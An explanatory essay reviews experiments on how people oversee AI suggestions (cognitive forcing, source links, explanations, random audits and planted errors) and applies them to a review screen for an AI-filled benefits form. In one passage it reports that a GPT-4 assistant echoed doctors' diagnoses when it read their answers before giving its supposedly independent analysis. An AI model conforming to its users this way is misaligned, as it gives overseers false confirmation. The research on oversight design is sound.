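Psychologists use the term cognitive forcing for designs that make people think before they can accept a suggestion. In the best-known test with AI, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals and choose an ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds for them, or answer before seeing them and then decide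 whether to change their answer.

When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing groups followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. They chose the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8%. But people with no AI chose correctly on 49% of the same questions, so forcing restored less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions.

Across all questions, accuracy was about the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong, these averages imply that it lowered accuracy when the AI was right, from about 72% to 67%. That five-point loss is an estimate and could be due to chance. If both effects held for an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, forcing would prevent about one mistake and add about five in every 100 decisions.

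A newer study, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), found no benefit. Its 48 participants (30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students) each classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs.

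The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but it was right on 90% of the recordings in the first block of ten, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. Participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer were less accurate than those who saw it first (52% against 65%).

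The first answers stayed about as accurate throughout, so participants could still hear the difference between normal and abnormal hearts, but many then changed a right answer to the AI's wrong one. Their confidence in their own judgement fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

The last block is a strange test of oversight, because the sound and the picture on the screen came from different recordings and the AI was always wrong. With just 24 people in each group, it is weak evidence that answering first does harm, but better evidence that people don't always stand by an answer they reached independently. The first block, when the AI was 90% accurate, was the most like working with a good form filler, and participants did worse in it than the AI would have done alone.

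Whether the doctor or the AI went first also made little difference in a trial with 70 doctors. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had them diagnose written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its reasoning with theirs. Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first, 82% when they went first, and 75% with conventional resources only. The difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's view first scored about nine points higher than those who went first. Going first took doctors about a minute longer per case, which could also be due to chance. The AI alone averaged 87%, so the trial is better evidence of how doctors use good advice than of how well they catch errors.

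Everett and colleagues also noticed that the doctors influenced the AI. Its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it could read the doctor's answers before giving its supposedly independent analysis, and in 3% when it went first. An AI form filler that asks the caseworker to enter the income first should therefore record its own figure before it receives hers, because otherwise a match between the two is weak evidence that the figure is right.

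Another kind of forcing is to ask people questions about the AI's work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained errors. Some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

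The group that answered the question about assumptions did significantly better than the "what if" group but not the control group, although the abstract describes that question as the most effective at reducing overreliance. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the control group. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, but the people who answered them accepted the most faulty work. An agency that chose a review screen based on caseworkers' preferences could easily choose one that leads them to accept more faulty work.

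Reading the source material first may be more useful than answering general questions about the AI's work. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) placed misinformation in AI answers and found that people who resisted it tended to read the task carefully at the start. Careful people may be more likely both to read closely and to resist misinformation, so this doesn't prove that making everyone read first would help.

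Forcing reviewers to make their own judgment is more promising when they can settle a disagreement with the AI. For example, a reviewer who enters a figure from a payslip can recheck the payslip if the AI's figure differs. In the heart-sound trial, participants could check the AI's answer only against what they heard.

### Showing sources

A source beside a field makes checking easier, which should lead people to check more. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 people and difficult factual questions. Each person saw some AI answers alone, some with an explanation, some with links to sources and some with both.

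| What people saw | Accepted a correct answer | Accepted a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Sources alone helped people with both correct and incorrect answers, which is unusual among these trials. They helped people tell the two apart instead of just making them more or less trusting. The rates for incorrect answers are high because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong.

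The benefit was limited because 189 of the 308 people never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 37% of the time when they opened a source and 24% when they didn't. Some of that gap may be because more careful people were more likely to open one. Sources also added about half a minute when the AI was wrong, to a task that otherwise took less than a minute.

A form filler could remove the need to click by showing the relevant line of the payslip beside the income field. That should help people catch the swapped digits, but it could make the outdated rent harder to catch, because the source would seem to confirm it.

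*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 doctors in dermatology answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its citations. They judged whether each citation supported the AI's answer and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong.

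When a doctor was right and the AI was wrong, doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought no citation supported the AI, but in only eight of 23 where they thought at least one did. They were also more likely to adopt correct advice when they thought a citation supported it, doing so 77% of the time, compared with 34% when they thought none did.

These groups were not randomly assigned, and a doctor who already found the AI's answer convincing may have read its citations more generously. Chanda and colleagues also had no group that saw the answers without citations, so the overall gain doesn't show how much the citations contributed. Still, the result fits the problem with Walker's rent, so the screen should at least show the date of the lease and a note that a newer one is in the file.

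### Explanations

Explanations are easier to add than good sources, because a language model can write one for any value. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations made people accept more correct answers but also more wrong ones. People accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent, although only three of the explanations did so. One of these claimed that over two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half.

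Other recent experiments mostly found that explanations increase acceptance without making people better at spotting errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 70% to 75%, but people overrode wrong advice about as often as before (38% against 40%). *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations increased reliance on the AI but not accuracy. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found through eye tracking that an explanation panel drew people's gaze away from the shift plan they were meant to review. Participants liked the explanations but accepted about as many suggestions as before.

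Explanations can help a great deal when the reader can test them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people logic questions from the American law school admission test, with AI answers that were right 60% of the time. People who saw only the answers scored 48.5%, and those who also saw an AI-written explanation scored 72.5%. The explanation raised agreement with correct answers from 62.5% to 89%, and the share of wrong answers that people replaced with the right one from 27.5% to 47.5%.

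The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles. A reader can compare a written argument with the wording of a logic question, but has to solve most of a visual puzzle again to check a description of it. This is consistent with the maze experiments, in which written directions did not help. However, each group had only 20 people. The two tasks also used different AI models, so better explanations may account for part of the success with logic questions.

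If an AI is very accurate, explanations can improve the average result even if they only make people trust it more. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, explanations raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Doctors' accuracy held steady even with bad advice. If these figures are percentage points, explanations would help laypeople on average whenever the AI was right more than about 62% of the time, and most AI form fillers should be well above that. But the gain would come from people leaving correct values alone, and an agency can get the same gain without explanations by not asking people to review those fields.

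An explanation for Walker's household size could read, "Counted Walker and her son; the daughter buys her own food." The caseworker could check this against the rule about children under 22, especially if the screen showed the rule. "Household size is based on the information provided" would give her nothing to check. No explanation would help if the software had no record of the daughter.

### Checking fewer fields more carefully

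The agency could also have the caseworker check fewer fields. Cohen and colleagues estimated the effect of a similar change on their visual puzzles. They took the answers of people who had seen the AI's probabilities and replaced them with the AI's answer wherever the AI clearly favoured one option. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 69.5%. The share of the AI's correct answers that were accepted rose from 76% to 95%, but the share of its wrong answers that were corrected fell from 37.5% to 31%.

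The policy improved accuracy by blocking incorrect changes, but it let slightly more AI errors through. The researchers calculated this afterwards and did not test how reviewers would behave if they saw only the doubtful cases. Reviewers might concentrate better, or they might become too suspicious because every case was doubtful.

Leaving a high-risk field blank avoids suggesting a wrong value, but it also removes the help a correct value would give. A rough calculation from the tax-return experiment, using the shares of returns that were fully correct when the figure was blank, correct or wrong, suggests that pre-filling produces more correct returns than a blank field only if the figure is right more than about 80% to 85% of the time. Some of those taxpayers were cheating, so the threshold for caseworkers could be quite different. If an agency found that its assistant got household size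 wrong in a quarter of cases, it would still make sense to leave that field blank and pre-fill addresses.

If nobody reviews some of the fields, the agency needs another way to detect errors in them. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal for experts to check random samples of medical AI's work. The same method would suit form fields such as copied addresses. A random sample won't catch most individual errors, but it can show that the software has started to misread a common type of payslip after an update. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy doctor to notice a system-wide failure.

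Planting errors in forms can measure how well people still check them. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, proposes that companies do this routinely and set thresholds at which the machine must defer to a person. If an agency planted one error in every ten forms, it would need 1,000 forms to plant 100 errors, enough to estimate its overall catch rate to within about ten percentage points. It would need several times as many forms to compare the catch rates for copying errors and household errors.

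Planting errors is less practical as a way to keep caseworkers alert. An AI that gets 0.5% of fields wrong averages one error per five 40-field forms. Planting one error in every ten forms would raise the number of errors by only half. To bring the rate back up to 5%, the agency would have to plant nearly two errors in every form, and caseworkers would spend much of their time correcting them. Duolingo and Anthropic used planted cases to measure reviewers, but neither reported whether planting made the reviewers more careful. If an agency plants errors in live forms, its software must restore the correct values before the forms go out.

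### A review screen for Walker's form

The table applies these findings to the 40-field application. The left-hand columns describe a possible design, and the last column shows which parts researchers have tested and which are inferred.

| Part of the form | What the caseworker does | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses and other copied details | Leaves them pre-filled; the agency audits a random sample | Inference from calculations with other tasks |
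| Monthly income | Types it from the payslip before seeing the assistant's figure | Tested for copying data, but not with an AI's figure as the second entry |
| Rent | Checks a pre-filled value beside the lease, its date and a note about any newer lease | Source links tested on factual questions; the date and note are untested |
| Household size | Starts with a blank field and asks who lives there and how old they are | Inference |
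| Fields the assistant left empty | Goes through a complete list of them before submitting | Marking omissions tested in company summaries |
| Errors planted in closed applications | Reviews them among her normal cases | Tested as a measurement, not as a way to improve attention |

This design would give the caseworker a good chance of finding all three wrong values and the missing earnings. It might also be quicker than a full check. If she spent a minute each on the income, rent, household and empty fields, she would need four minutes instead of ten. Those times are guesses, and the household question could take much longer if the answer was complicated.

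The parts could also interfere with one another. A caseworker who has just dealt with four prominent items may assume that the rest of the form is fine, as she might with highlights. To test this, an agency could randomly assign caseworkers to this screen or the ordinary pre-filled one and give both groups the same closed applications with the same planted errors. It should count the errors left at the end, including any the caseworkers introduced, and the minutes spent. Some of the planted errors should be in the addresses, which the new screen doesn't prompt caseworkers to check.
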